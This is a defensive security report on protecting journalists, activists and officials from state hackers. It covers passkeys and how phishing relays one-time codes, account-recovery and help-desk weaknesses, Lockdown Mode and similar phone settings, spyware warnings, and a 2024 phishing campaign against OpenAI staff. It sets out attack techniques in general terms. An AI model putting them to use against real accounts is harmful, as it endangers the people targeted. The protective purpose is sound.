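Some protections, such as code written in Rust and automatic updates, work without users doing anything, while others help only people who find them and switch them on. CISA and its partners ask for multifactor authentication by default, for instance, but they advise people at high risk only to "consider" Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting that limits some features to improve security.

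A default is justified when it causes ordinary users little inconvenience and prevents attacks on many of them. Automatic updates easily meet this test, and so does multifactor authentication, provided that people can recover their accounts. Defaults are especially valuable for people who don't know they are at risk, such as a minister's diary secretary or an activist's cousin. They won't look for a special setting, and an attacker who gets into their accounts can read what the minister or the activist wrote to them.

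Making a protection optional makes sense when it removes features most people want. If Apple switched on Lockdown Mode for everyone, hundreds of millions of people would lose features to prevent attacks that few of them will face, and many would probably switch it off. For Pellegrino, the same loss might be well worth it. But an optional setting works badly for people who lack the time or expertise to find it, which is the problem Secure by Design is supposed to solve.

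In the pledge, CISA suggests, among other methods, a "seat belt chime", a repeated reminder to people who have not turned on multifactor authentication. A software maker could use similar reminders to offer stronger settings to people it has reason to think are at risk, such as those who have received a threat notification. The reminder should link to the setting and explain plainly what the person will lose by turning it on.

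## Sign-in and account recovery that resist phishing

Multifactor authentication stops someone who has only a stolen password, but attackers can also trick people into giving up most kinds of sign-in code. A passkey or security key prevents this because the user has no code to give away. It can't protect an account that an attacker can enter another way, such as by persuading support staff to reset it.

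### Why attackers can relay codes

Suppose an attacker sends Ana Reyes, the imaginary sanctions researcher, a link to a copy of her email provider's login page. She types her password, and the attacker's software immediately enters it on the real page. The provider texts her a six-digit code. She types it into the fake page, and the software passes it on. The provider has received the right password and code, so it lets the attacker in. The false Signal chatbot that asked Dutch victims for their verification codes exploited the same weakness.

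Codes from an authenticator app are no safer against this trick. The app calculates a new code every 30 to 60 seconds from a secret it shares with the provider. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019) that the app cannot detect which website the owner is typing the code into. The code's short lifetime doesn't help much, since software can relay a code in seconds.

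Some providers send a prompt to the owner's phone instead. The prompt can show where the sign-in is coming from, which gives a careful owner a chance to refuse. But attackers can send one request after another until the owner accepts one just to stop them. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards agency NIST, no longer allows prompts that people approve after only comparing two codes.

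NIST calls a sign-in method phishing-resistant if it withholds usable sign-in data from impostor sites "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). Anything people type in by hand fails this test, including passwords, text codes, app codes and printed backup codes.

### How passkeys and security keys work

When Reyes creates a passkey for her email account, her device generates a private key, which can sign data, and a linked public key, which can only check signatures. The provider stores the public key, and the private key stays on her device or in a service such as Google Password Manager that copies it between her devices. The device also records which site the passkey belongs to, in this case example.com. A security key is a small piece of hardware that does the same job, and Reyes would plug it in or hold it against her phone.

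Under the web standard for this kind of sign-in, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), signing in then works as follows:

1. The provider sends her browser a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The browser checks the address of the page that is asking. A page at login.example.com may ask for passkeys that belong to login.example.com or example.com, but not for those of an unrelated site.
3. The device looks for a passkey for that site and asks Reyes to approve its use, usually with a fingerprint, a face scan, a PIN or a touch of the security key.
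4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the page's address.
5. The provider checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are correct.

Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can record one sign-in and replay it later. A thief who copies the provider's database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything.

Suppose the attacker registers examp1e.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l, and puts a perfect copy of the login page at login.examp1e.com. The attacker's software can fetch a real challenge from the provider and pass it to Reyes's browser. If the fake page requests a passkey for examp1e.com, her device has none. If it requests the one for example.com, the browser blocks the request at step 2. Either way, the device signs nothing, so the attacker has nothing to relay, even if Reyes doesn't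 notice the numeral. If a faulty browser skipped its check, the signed data would still contain the fake address, and the provider would reject it at step 5.

### How well strong sign-in works

The best field data on targeted attacks are old. Doerfler and colleagues, from Google and New York University, examined attempts made between February and May 2018 to break into Google accounts. Google asks for extra proof when a sign-in looks suspicious, and the researchers counted how often attackers failed to provide it. Their data on targeted attacks covered 214 accounts and 453 requests for proof.

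| Proof requested | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% | Too few cases |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 2 of 2 |

The difference between text codes and prompts in targeted attacks is probably not due to chance. The result for security keys is much less certain. In *New research* (2019), Google reported that nobody who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but the study's sample included only two targeted attacks on accounts with security keys. A method that stops half of all attacks would stop both a quarter of the time. Even for bulk phishing, the margin of error for security keys was 28 percentage points.

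The hackers may also have been less capable than a state. Google said it had been investigating criminals who charged about $750 to break into a single account and kept trying for more than a month.

A larger study found multifactor authentication more effective, but mostly against ordinary attackers. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft's business accounts between April and September 2022. It estimated that attackers broke into about 1% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction in risk of more than 99%. Some of that difference may come from other precautions, since organisations that turn on multifactor authentication are probably more careful in general.

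The researchers also examined 7,861 accounts with multifactor authentication where attackers had tried to use a leaked password. The extra step stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text codes failed 1.66% of the time and Microsoft's authenticator app about 1%. The researchers did not report a separate result for security keys. The 98.6% figure is not a good estimate of a high-risk user's own odds, because most people who try leaked passwords are not after a particular victim. Google's 76% for text codes, though older, is closer to a dissident's situation.

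Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) built two working attacks on passkeys in the laboratory for *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*. One required a tampered device that generated keys the attacker already knew. The other required the attacker to intercept the victim's traffic and change which certificates the browser trusted, so that the browser accepted a fake site at the real address. The researchers concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". An attacker who can tamper with a victim's device or browser usually no longer needs to phish them.

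The case for passkeys depends more on how they work than on counts of attacks. That is a good enough reason to choose them, because a fake sign-in page gets no usable signature, however convincing it looks.

### Ways around a passkey

The simplest way for an attacker to get around a passkey is to use a weaker sign-in method that the account still accepts. On a fake page, the attacker can claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask Reyes for her password and a text code instead. If the provider lets her, she can prevent this by removing the weaker methods, but she then has fewer ways to sign in when something goes wrong.

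Microsoft is making that decision for many organisations. It set 1 September 2026 as the date to start making passkeys the default in Entra ID, its sign-in system for organisations, and it plans to stop delivering text and voice codes itself on 1 February 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft and Google push passkeys deeper into workplace authentication*. This is more than CISA and its partners asked of software makers in 2024. Organisations that still need text codes will be able to pay another company to deliver them.

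**Recovery by email or text.** Websites often require less proof from people who have lost a device than for a normal sign-in. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) opened accounts on 71 websites, turned on multifactor authentication, and then pretended to have lost their phone and backup codes. They got back into 37 accounts. For 26 of these, they needed only access to the linked email account, so an attacker who controlled that email account could probably have got in too.

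An email account that can reset other accounts needs the strongest protection. A second passkey or security key is a safer backup than a phone number or another email address. The user has to set up and store the backup, and may permanently lose access to the account if they lose both keys.

An attacker may get into an account by deceiving the help desk. Amft and colleagues looked at the help pages of 1,303 websites and found that 38% told users to contact support if they lost their second factor. In the test of 71 websites, the researchers wrote to support teams where necessary and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. Four websites restored access without asking anything further. Others asked for details such as the account's creation date or the company's address, which an attacker could find in the victim's inbox or through the research states do before an attack.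 The researchers owned the accounts, so their success rate does not show how often an impostor would succeed.

Three websites waited between 3 and 14 days before turning off multifactor authentication, and sent the account owner several warnings in the meantime. This is a good safeguard unless the attacker also controls the owner's inbox. An employer's help desk can call staff back on a number it already holds, or ask a colleague who knows them to confirm the request. These checks mean that people who really have lost their phone wait longer to get back to work.

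A passkey can't stop a thief who has copied a user's cookies, as the attackers linked to APT29 did, because websites don't ask for the passkey again while the user stays signed in. Installing updates makes this theft harder. Signing out when finished can make a stolen cookie useless sooner, but the user then has to sign in more often.

A phone backup can carry a signed-in session to another device. Google warns in *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program* that an iCloud backup includes the Google account signed in on the iPhone. Anyone who breaks into the iCloud account may be able to restore that backup on a new phone and open the Google account. Google recommends adding security keys to the iCloud account as well.

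**Permission for a malicious app.** An attacker can offer a useful-looking app, such as a calendar tool, that asks for permission to read the user's email. The request appears on the provider's genuine page, so the passkey works normally and the address is correct. If the user agrees, the attacker can read the email through the app. The best defence is to connect very few apps and remove old ones, which may mean giving up some convenient tools.

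In August 2026 Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described attacks on passkeys that people sync through Google Password Manager on Windows. The attacker must already have infected the computer (Jungco, 2026, *Google Password Manager Attacks Hijack Synced Passkeys*). The malware exploits how the password manager trusts devices and syncs passkeys between them, and does not break the cryptography (Jadhav, 2026, *Unit 42 finds attacks targeting Google-synced passkeys on Windows*).

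*Pass the Passkey* (Olshtein, 2026) describes websites that weaken passkey sign-in by failing to check whether the device has verified its user, for example by fingerprint or PIN. On such a site, the passkey proves only that someone has the device, so it no longer counts as multifactor authentication.

A passkey stored on a hardware security key can't be stolen the way a synced passkey can, because the private key never leaves the hardware. Having to touch the key also makes it harder for malware to use it secretly. But malware can still steal the session cookie after the owner signs in. People with very sensitive accounts can use a separate, regularly updated device for them, if they can afford one and don't mind carrying it.

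### Google's Advanced Protection Program

Google combines several of these defences in its Advanced Protection Program, which it launched in late 2017, according to Vumetric's *Google removes enrollment barrier for prospective Advanced Protection Program users* (2024). Google recommends the programme to journalists, activists, political campaign staff, business leaders, IT administrators and anyone else whose account contains valuable or sensitive information. It is free apart from the cost of any security keys, and people can enrol themselves.

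Members need a passkey or security key to sign in on a new device. Google lets only its own apps and verified outside apps read members' email and files, and only with their permission. It also cancels app passwords, which some older programs use in place of two-step sign-in. Google runs extra checks on downloads, and Android phones accept apps only from verified stores. If a member loses access, Google takes a few days to confirm their identity before letting them back in.

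These rules protect well against phishing, malicious apps and careless account recovery, but less well against stolen sessions, because a browser that stays signed in may not require the key again.

Until July 2024, people needed two physical security keys to enrol in Google's Advanced Protection Program. *Passkeys are now available for high risk users* (Chatterjee and Hoyt, 2024) explains that Google began to accept a passkey instead because some people, such as a journalist in a war zone, may be unable to buy or get hold of keys. New members must also add recovery options, such as a phone number and email address, or another passkey or security key. A second key is the better choice for anyone who can keep it somewhere safe, since an attacker may be able to take over a phone number or an old email account.

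The programme is also open to organisations, whose administrators can let staff enrol but can't make them. According to Google's *Protect users with the Advanced Protection Program*, administrators handle recovery for staff who lose their keys, which makes the administrators attractive targets. They can also allow one-time codes on equipment that doesn't support passkeys, though Google says this weakens security. In *Guard against targeted attacks*, Google advises organisations to enrol more than the obvious targets over time, because many attacks start with people who seem unimportant. A charity that enrols its director should therefore also enrol whoever manages the director's calendar.

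Google's announcements report the number of free keys, not the number of members. Google gave keys to over 10,000 high-risk users in 2021, according to its *Delivering 10,000 security keys to high risk users*, and Chatterjee and Hoyt wrote that its partners had distributed more than 200,000 by July 2024. If all members used free keys, membership was probably well below 200,000, because each person needed two keys and some recipients may never have enrolled. But others bought their own keys, so the count doesn't set an upper or lower limit on membership.

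### Lockout, cost and forced unlocking

Strong sign-in makes losing a device more serious. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked them to verify their identity with it. Doerfler and colleagues found that most lockouts were short, with over 97% of users getting into their accounts soon afterwards. Among people who had already turned on two-step sign-in, 67% of requests for a security key succeeded, compared with 82% for text codes. Almost all security key failures came from people who gave up or chose another method, so having the key to hand seems harder than using it.

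Permanent lockout is a greater danger. Amft and colleagues failed to recover 30 of their 71 accounts, and only 16 of the websites had explicitly warned them that this could happen. They lost 13 accounts because they refused to provide identity documents or similar records. An activist who writes under a false name could likewise have to choose between losing an account and revealing who they are.

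*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) notes that people can lose a passkey along with the device that holds it. Syncing reduces this risk but makes users dependent on a company such as Apple or Google, whose account they still need to get into from a new device. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (2025) explains that NIST's guidelines tell providers to encourage users to register at least two separate means of sign-in. For a high-risk user, that could mean a passkey on a phone and a security key in another building.

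Passkeys are free for anyone whose phone supports them. Google's own security key cost about $30 in 2021, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Gives Security Keys to 10,000 high-risk Users* (2021), so two would have cost about $60 per person. That is a negligible expense for most companies but might not be for a small newsroom in exile, so free keys are still worthwhile even though Google now accepts passkeys.

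Passkeys offer little protection when police or border officers make someone unlock their phone. The fingerprint or PIN that unlocks the phone often approves its passkeys too, and the officers can read any account that is already signed in. Shared devices pose a similar problem. W3C points out that everyone who has enrolled a fingerprint on a device or knows its PIN can use the same accounts. Someone with an abusive partner should therefore check whose fingerprints their phone accepts and change the PIN, if it is safe.

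A traveller who expects a search can sign out of sensitive accounts, take a phone without synced passkeys and leave the security key with someone they trust, so that officers can't take it along with the phone. The traveller won't be able to use those accounts during the trip, and officers may not believe that they can't open them. Where refusal could lead to detention or violence, keeping little on the phone is safer than relying on keeping it locked.

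## Hardened phone settings and warnings to targets

Strong sign-in protects an account, but it can't stop a zero-click exploit from infecting a phone. Apple, Google and WhatsApp offer optional settings that make infection harder by restricting features attackers could use. All three also warn people who appear to have been targeted with spyware.

### Apple's Lockdown Mode

Zero-click attacks exploit flaws in the code that processes messages, calls and other data from strangers. Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022 for iPhones, iPads and Macs, blocks much of this data. The flaws may still exist, but the attacker has fewer ways to reach them. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* describes these changes:

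| Feature | What Lockdown Mode does | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Blocks most attachments, except certain images, videos and audio, and disables links and link previews | Documents have to arrive another way |
| FaceTime | Blocks calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days | Calls from new contacts, and some features during calls |
| Web browsing | Blocks certain complex web technologies | Some sites load slowly, lack images or don't work |
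| Apple services | Blocks invitations from people the user has never invited | Some shared services, and Game Center |
| Photos | Removes location data from shared photos and hides shared albums | Shared albums on that device |
| Cables | Requires the owner to unlock the phone before it connects to a computer or accessory | Some convenience |
| Configuration profiles | Blocks new profiles and enrolment in an employer's management system | New staff must enrol their phone before they turn the mode on |
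| Networks | Turns off 2G and stops the phone joining insecure wifi automatically | Mobile coverage where only 2G exists |

Lockdown Mode blocks some web technologies, including just-in-time compilation, according to Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode*. Browsers normally use this process to turn a page's JavaScript into fast machine code while the page is running. The process is complicated, and attackers have often exploited flaws in it. Users can exempt sites they trust from the web restrictions, but exempting a news site popular with exiles would be risky because attackers hack sites that their targets already visit.

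Users have to turn on Lockdown Mode separately on each iPhone, iPad and Mac, although turning it on for an iPhone also turns it on for a paired Apple Watch. Someone who protects only the phone may leave the same messages exposed on a laptop.

The cable restriction can also help when someone else has the phone. Schneier on Security's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* (2026) credits Lockdown Mode with protecting a journalist's device from investigators, not mercenary spyware.

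Lockdown Mode doesn't stop people from typing a password into a fake page or giving a verification code to an impostor. Ordinary phone calls and plain text messages still work, so someone posing as an official can still get in touch. The limits on attachments apply to Apple's Messages app, so files sent through other messaging apps need a separate defence.

### Android's Advanced Protection

Google added a comparable setting in Android 16. Google's *Advanced Protection* (2025) presents it as an extension of the Advanced Protection Program, which protects Google accounts. The setting protects the phone itself, and the Android management site Bayton notes that people can use it without joining the programme.

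Advanced Protection differs from Lockdown Mode mainly in how it treats apps. Google's *Improve device security with Advanced Protection for Android* explains that the phone refuses to install apps from unknown sources. This would have blocked apps from the fake stores that Earth Empusa set up for Uyghur users. It also prevents people from installing a messaging or privacy app from its maker's website when the official store doesn't offer it in their country. If they already have such an app, the phone stops updating it, so it becomes less safe over time.

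Android also limits accessibility services to verified tools. These services read the screen and tap buttons for disabled people, abilities that are also very useful to spyware. In Chrome, the setting turns off a JavaScript optimiser and an advanced graphics technology. It also blocks 2G on phones that support this and adds checks on memory use in some apps, which can slow the phone down. One feature monitors notifications from supported chat apps for scams, which some users may dislike.

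Users can't turn off these protections one at a time. This prevents a malicious app from quietly disabling one of them, but a person who can't accept one restriction has to do without the rest.

The most original feature is Intrusion Logging, which saves encrypted records of activity on the phone to the user's Google account. Google says only the user can read them. Spyware often deletes its traces from the phone, so a copy stored elsewhere gives investigators something to examine. Users can skip this feature during setup, but if they turn it on later, the logs won't cover earlier attacks.

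### WhatsApp's strict settings

In January 2026 WhatsApp introduced Strict Account Settings. Meta's *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings* (2026) says the settings block attachments and media from unknown senders and silence calls from people the user doesn't know.

Silencing WhatsApp calls can help protect a phone from spyware. In the 2019 attacks, Pegasus got onto phones through a flaw in how WhatsApp handled incoming calls. Meta (2023) explains that when a call is silenced, its server now sends the phone only a stripped-down notice, so the phone never has to process data that the caller controls.

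MacRumors' *WhatsApp Launches Strict Account Settings for High-Risk Users* (2026) gives WhatsApp's list of the other changes. The app turns off link previews, lets only contacts or a smaller chosen group add the user to groups, and hides the user's photo and online status from everyone else, which gives an attacker slightly less to research. It also turns on two-step verification, a PIN that does the same job as Signal's Registration Lock. WhatsApp's list doesn't mention limits on linking a computer to the account, so users should still check their linked devices.

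These settings are awkward for a reporter who publishes a WhatsApp number for tips, because strangers can no longer send photos or documents. The reporter could receive them on a second phone that holds nothing sensitive. The settings also allow files from everyone in the user's contacts, so an attacker who has taken over a friend's account could still send one.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

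All these settings depend on people knowing that they are at risk. WhatsApp has moved some of its code to the memory-safe language Rust, which WhatsApp (2026) says helps protect photos, videos and messages from spyware. Users benefit from this without changing anything.

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement is always on in every iPhone 17 model and the iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains that the phone organises memory by type of data and gives each small block a secret tag, which a program must present to read or write the block. If, for example, an overlong contact name runs into the next block, the tags don't match, so the hardware stops the write and the phone can close the app. The phone also changes a block's tag before reusing it, which stops attacks that rely on an old reference to that memory.

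The tags work only while they stay secret. Apple therefore designed the chip so that attackers can't learn anything about a tag from how long a tag check takes, and the phone often resets the random generator that chooses tags. Apple says researchers have bypassed the tagging on Google's Pixel phones, where Android offers it to users who turn on Advanced Protection. Apple has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the comparison relies on published research.

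Apple's attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones but could not get any of them to work, even after replacing the old flaws with new ones. Apple admits that some errors can survive, such as an overflow that stays inside one block and so doesn't meet a different tag. Makers of other apps also have to adopt the tagging themselves.

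Outside researchers have since bypassed the protection on a Mac. TechRadar reports that a team from the company Calif built the exploit in five days with help from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to the team's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit* (2026), it uses two flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a computer with Apple's M5 chip. The attacker must already be able to run code on the Mac, so this exploit alone could not infect a device remotely, and nobody has shown that it works on an iPhone. Still, it shows that Apple's tests missed at least one way around the protection. Apple said it aimed to make attacks much more expensive, but AI models may make them cheaper again.

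Memory Integrity Enforcement is still especially valuable to people who don't know that a state is interested in them, such as a dissident's relatives, if they can afford a recent iPhone.

### How well does Lockdown Mode work?

In March 2026, Apple said it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to heise online's *Apple*. Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) repeated in August that Apple had not seen such an attack. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, head of Amnesty International's Security Lab, told TechCrunch that he and his colleagues had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*.

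There is also some evidence of failed attacks. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International have documented several successful infections of iPhones with Pegasus and Predator, and SC Media's *Apple* reports that the spyware could not get through Lockdown Mode. According to heise online, some spyware doesn't activate if it detects that the mode is on. Its makers may fear that a failed attempt would expose an expensive exploit. This protects the target as well as a technical block would, but researchers learn little about whether the exploit would have succeeded.

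The lack of known infections is weak evidence that none have happened. Investigators can examine only the phones that people bring them, and advanced spyware can disappear before they look. Apple has not published how many people use Lockdown Mode, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many infections to expect among them. People who turn it on are probably also quicker to install updates. Apple's statement covers only mercenary spyware, not tools that states build for themselves.

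On the other hand, Lockdown Mode users include many of the people most likely to face these attacks and to have their phones examined afterwards. If the mode did very little, researchers would probably have found an infected phone with it turned on in nearly four years. The evidence can't show that Lockdown Mode is impenetrable, but is strong enough to justify the inconvenience for someone with a real reason to fear spyware.

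Lockdown Mode users still need updates, partly because their phones still process some images. In September 2026 Apple fixed a zero-day in its graphics software that let a malicious file run code. TechRadar's *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* quotes Apple as saying attackers may have used the flaw against specific individuals.

### Should people restart their phones every week?

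Security advice for people at risk often includes restarting the phone weekly. A restart can remove spyware that exists only in the phone's memory, and CERT-FR says the most advanced spyware is often of this kind. The operator then has to infect the phone again, which may use up or expose a valuable exploit.

A restart doesn't remove spyware that a person has installed as an app, including most stalkerware and the malicious apps that Earth Empusa distributed, because the app can start again. It also can't undo a completed theft. One of the programs that attackers installed with DarkSword copied the owner's data and then stopped, so a restart several days later would not have helped. If the phone still has the flaw that let the spyware in, a zero-click attack can reinfect it within minutes.

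A weekly restart is therefore worth the minute it takes, but installing an update is far more useful because it can stop the attacker from getting back in. Most updates restart the phone anyway.

Restarting also protects the data on a seized phone. Bayton explains that a restart clears the decryption keys from memory until the owner next unlocks the phone. Android's Advanced Protection restarts the phone automatically after it has been locked for 72 hours. A phone in daily use never stays locked that long, so the automatic restart doesn't replace a weekly one.

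### What a threat notification means

Apple sends a threat notification when it detects activity consistent with a mercenary spyware attack on a particular user. It relies solely on its own threat intelligence and investigations, and it doesn't say what activity it looks for because spyware makers could use that information to avoid detection. The secrecy makes sense, but it means outsiders can't check how often Apple is right. Even the organisations that help recipients don't know what caused a particular warning.

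Apple calls the notifications "high-confidence alerts" but says its investigations can never achieve absolute certainty. A warning is good evidence that someone has targeted the recipient. Access Now, a digital rights nonprofit, explains in its advice to recipients that a warning does not show whether the attack succeeded or who was behind it. Apple never attributes attacks to a particular attacker or region.

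In August 2026, Apple made its warnings harder to miss by adding an alert on the iPhone's Lock Screen and in Settings to the messages and account-page banner it already used. On 13 August it sent a new round of warnings to people in 110 countries, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026). John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called the scale and geographic diversity of public posts about the warnings "pretty unprecedented" and took them as a clear sign that "something bigger is going on".

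He may be right, but the redesign could account for some of the increase, since people are more likely to post about a warning they have noticed. The number of countries doesn't show whether he is, because Apple doesn't say how many people it warned. A round in April 2024 reached 92 countries, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns Users in 92 Countries About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2024), but Apple could have warned a single journalist in one of those countries or several hundred.

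### The October 2026 warnings

Apple began another round of spyware warnings on 29 October, covering users in 99 countries. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) identifies two recipients. Ragıp Soylu, the Turkey bureau chief of Middle East Eye, said it was his third such warning that year. Radwan Mortada, a Lebanese investigative journalist and filmmaker, said that Pegasus had targeted his phone in 2017 and 2021. He was worried about his sources as well as himself.

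Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger confirmed that the round of warnings also reached members of the German parliament and government. The government has not said how many officials received a warning or whether Chancellor Friedrich Merz was one of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Issues iPhone Spyware Warnings in 99 Countries* (2026). Citing the Financial Times, Business Today's *iPhone spyware alert* reports that the attackers used a zero-click flaw and needed only their targets' phone numbers. It also says officials thought a state was almost certainly responsible. Nobody has publicly identified the state or the spyware maker.

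Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) said it did not know whether the warnings indicated actual infections or only attempts. It still told recipients to assume that their device may have been compromised and to contact the agency directly, according to Hindustan Times' *Germany warns prominent public figures about possible iPhone hack*. This advice is sensible because an official who treats a clean phone as infected loses some time and convenience, while one who trusts an infected phone may keep revealing confidential conversations for weeks.

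Costin Raiu, a threat researcher who verified several victims' notifications, told Smalley that the logs had so far shown no trace of who was behind the attacks. He still referred to the incidents as breaches, so his statement does not suggest that the attacks failed. Even logs with no sign of compromise could result from a failed attack, spyware that had erased its traces, or a mistaken warning.

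### What to do after a warning

Recipients should first check that the warning is real. They can type in the address of their Apple account page themselves, sign in, and look for a banner at the top. Scammers can imitate a notification's wording and sender address, but they can't add a banner to the real account page. Apple says that a genuine notification never asks anyone to click a link, open a file, install an app or profile, or give a password or verification code by email or phone.

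As a next step, Apple recommends turning on Lockdown Mode, which restarts the phone, but Access Now stresses that investigators need to preserve evidence quickly because a device overwrites data every minute it stays on. It suggests making a backup if an examination isn't immediately possible. It makes sense to contact a helpline from another device and ask what to do first. Someone who can't get a quick answer could make the backup, then install any available update and turn on Lockdown Mode. They should keep sensitive conversations off the phone in the meantime. Wiping it straight away would probably destroy the evidence.

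Apple refers recipients of its spyware warnings to Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, which is open at all hours and offers tailored advice to activists, journalists and other members of civil society. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International's Security Lab investigate spyware on the phones of people in these groups. Investigators typically search system files and logs for traces of spyware and compare the dates of those traces with the person's travel, work and suspicious messages. Some also ask another organisation to check the result, to reduce the risk of a mistaken finding.

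These examinations take time, and each large round of warnings sends people in many countries to the same few nonprofits. Citizen Lab points out that one warning can start an investigation that uncovers further cases. A recipient who seeks help may therefore also protect people who never received a warning.

Officials and company employees would normally contact their own security team or a national agency such as Germany's BSI. For other people, going to the authorities can be dangerous. Access Now strongly recommends asking a lawyer whether it is safe, since the government that runs the agency could also be the spyware maker's customer. This concern applies in democracies too. German police and intelligence agencies have used commercial spyware, including Pegasus, according to Hindustan Times.

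In Britain, the NCSC offers two services to people at high risk. Its Account Registration Service alerts them if the agency learns of an incident affecting a personal account they have registered. Personal Internet Protection warns them when their device tries to reach a website the agency knows to be malicious, and blocks the connection. Blocking can help against fake login pages and some infected websites, but it is much less likely to help against a zero-click message or a site the NCSC hasn't discovered yet.

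Commercial apps that promise to find spyware can report that an infected device is clean, so they are a poor substitute for an expert examination. They look for a limited set of known signs, and the phone's sandbox stops them from inspecting many of the places where spyware hides. According to Access Now, the leading spyware makers also test their products against popular detection tools before selling them.

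Little is known about what most recipients do after a warning. Scott-Railton told Smalley that Apple had redesigned its notifications to drive people to act, and that this seemed to be working, judging by the number who had gone public. But people who post a screenshot of the warning may not have secured their phones. Apple could answer the question better than anyone by publishing how many recipients turn on Lockdown Mode after a warning.

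### False alarms and missing warnings

Apple doesn't publish an error rate for its warnings, and forensic examinations can't easily supply one. Citizen Lab could not confirm an infection on Francesco Cancellato's phone, for instance, but that doesn't mean WhatsApp was wrong to warn him.

Because spyware targets so few people, a company needs very strong evidence before warning a user, or it will frighten many people who were not targeted. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers target 1,000 of a billion phone users, and a detection system finds all 1,000 but wrongly flags one in a million of the rest. It would send about 1,000 false alarms, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. If Apple demands more evidence before sending a warning, it will send fewer false alarms but also fail to warn some real targets.

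Other targets receive no warning because the company never detects the attack. Threat notifications about mercenary spyware also don't cover stalkerware installed by a partner, or a Signal account that an attacker has linked to another computer. A warning may also come too late. Ciro Pellegrino received his almost three months after the attacks with Graphite began.

Not having received a warning therefore doesn't show that a phone is safe. Apple advises people with good reason to think mercenary spyware may target them to turn on Lockdown Mode, even if they have never received a warning. An exiled journalist whose colleagues have received warnings has such a reason. Getting used to Lockdown Mode's restrictions before an attack is better than turning them on after someone has copied the phone's contents.

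## State targeting of people who work on AI

Apple's warnings in October 2026 went to the usual kinds of target, such as journalists and members of parliament. The public record on people who work on AI is much shorter, and consists mainly of a few attempts to steal their logins or infect their computers, a conviction for stealing AI secrets, a criminal case that has not reached trial, and many unconfirmed suspicions.

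This evidence varies a lot in strength. If a security company catches a malicious email, someone certainly attempted an attack, but the email alone doesn't identify the sender. Attributions and criminal charges are only accusations, whereas a conviction means prosecutors have proved their case. Press reports can be right long before any official finding, but readers often can't check their sources.

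| Case | Best public evidence | Alleged link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Observed attempt, which OpenAI confirmed | Suspected link to China, with little evidence |
| TA419, 2026 | Observed attempts and attribution by a security company | Security company sees alignment with China, which denies cyberespionage |
| Attacks on technology companies, 2025–26 | Attribution by a security company | Over half of state-sponsored intrusions attributed to China, which says it opposes hacking |
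| Linwei Ding, 2026 | Conviction | Theft for China's benefit was part of the prosecution's case |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, 2026 | Criminal charge of illegal interception, which he denies | Not part of the charge, and he denies spying for Saudi Arabia |
| Jensen Huang, 2026 | Press reports | No official finding of spying, and China rejects the reports |

### The false ChatGPT support requests

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed a small number of OpenAI employees asking for help. The email had an attachment called "some problems.zip", which contained a shortcut. Opening the shortcut would have displayed what looked like ChatGPT error messages while installing the SugarGh0st remote access trojan in the background. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) explains that the attackers could then have run commands, taken screenshots and copied data. OpenAI suspects that the attackers, a group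 known as SweetSpecter, are based in China.

A year later, TA415 used a similar shortcut file in the emails impersonating a congressman, but its targets saw only a corrupt PDF. SweetSpecter's decoy was more convincing because it contained what the email had promised.

The disguise also suited a software company, where employees expect complaints from strangers and ignoring them looks like bad service. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, which describes the same campaign, adds that the sender used a free email account and wanted an introduction to "technical personnel". An employee who opened nothing could still have helped the attackers by forwarding the email to an engineer, who would then have received it from a colleague.

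Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Almost all the addresses the group wrote to across its campaigns seemed to be public, so finding them may have taken little effort.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from what it calls a credible source, whose security team had seen the emails going to corporate and personal accounts. OpenAI's security team then contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts.

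That check doesn't show what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts, and OpenAI doesn't say. It concludes more broadly that it blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes", but a company's filters don't normally cover its employees' private email. Someone who opened the file at home could have infected a computer that held saved passwords or conversations with colleagues. OpenAI reports no such infection, but the information it published doesn't rule one out.

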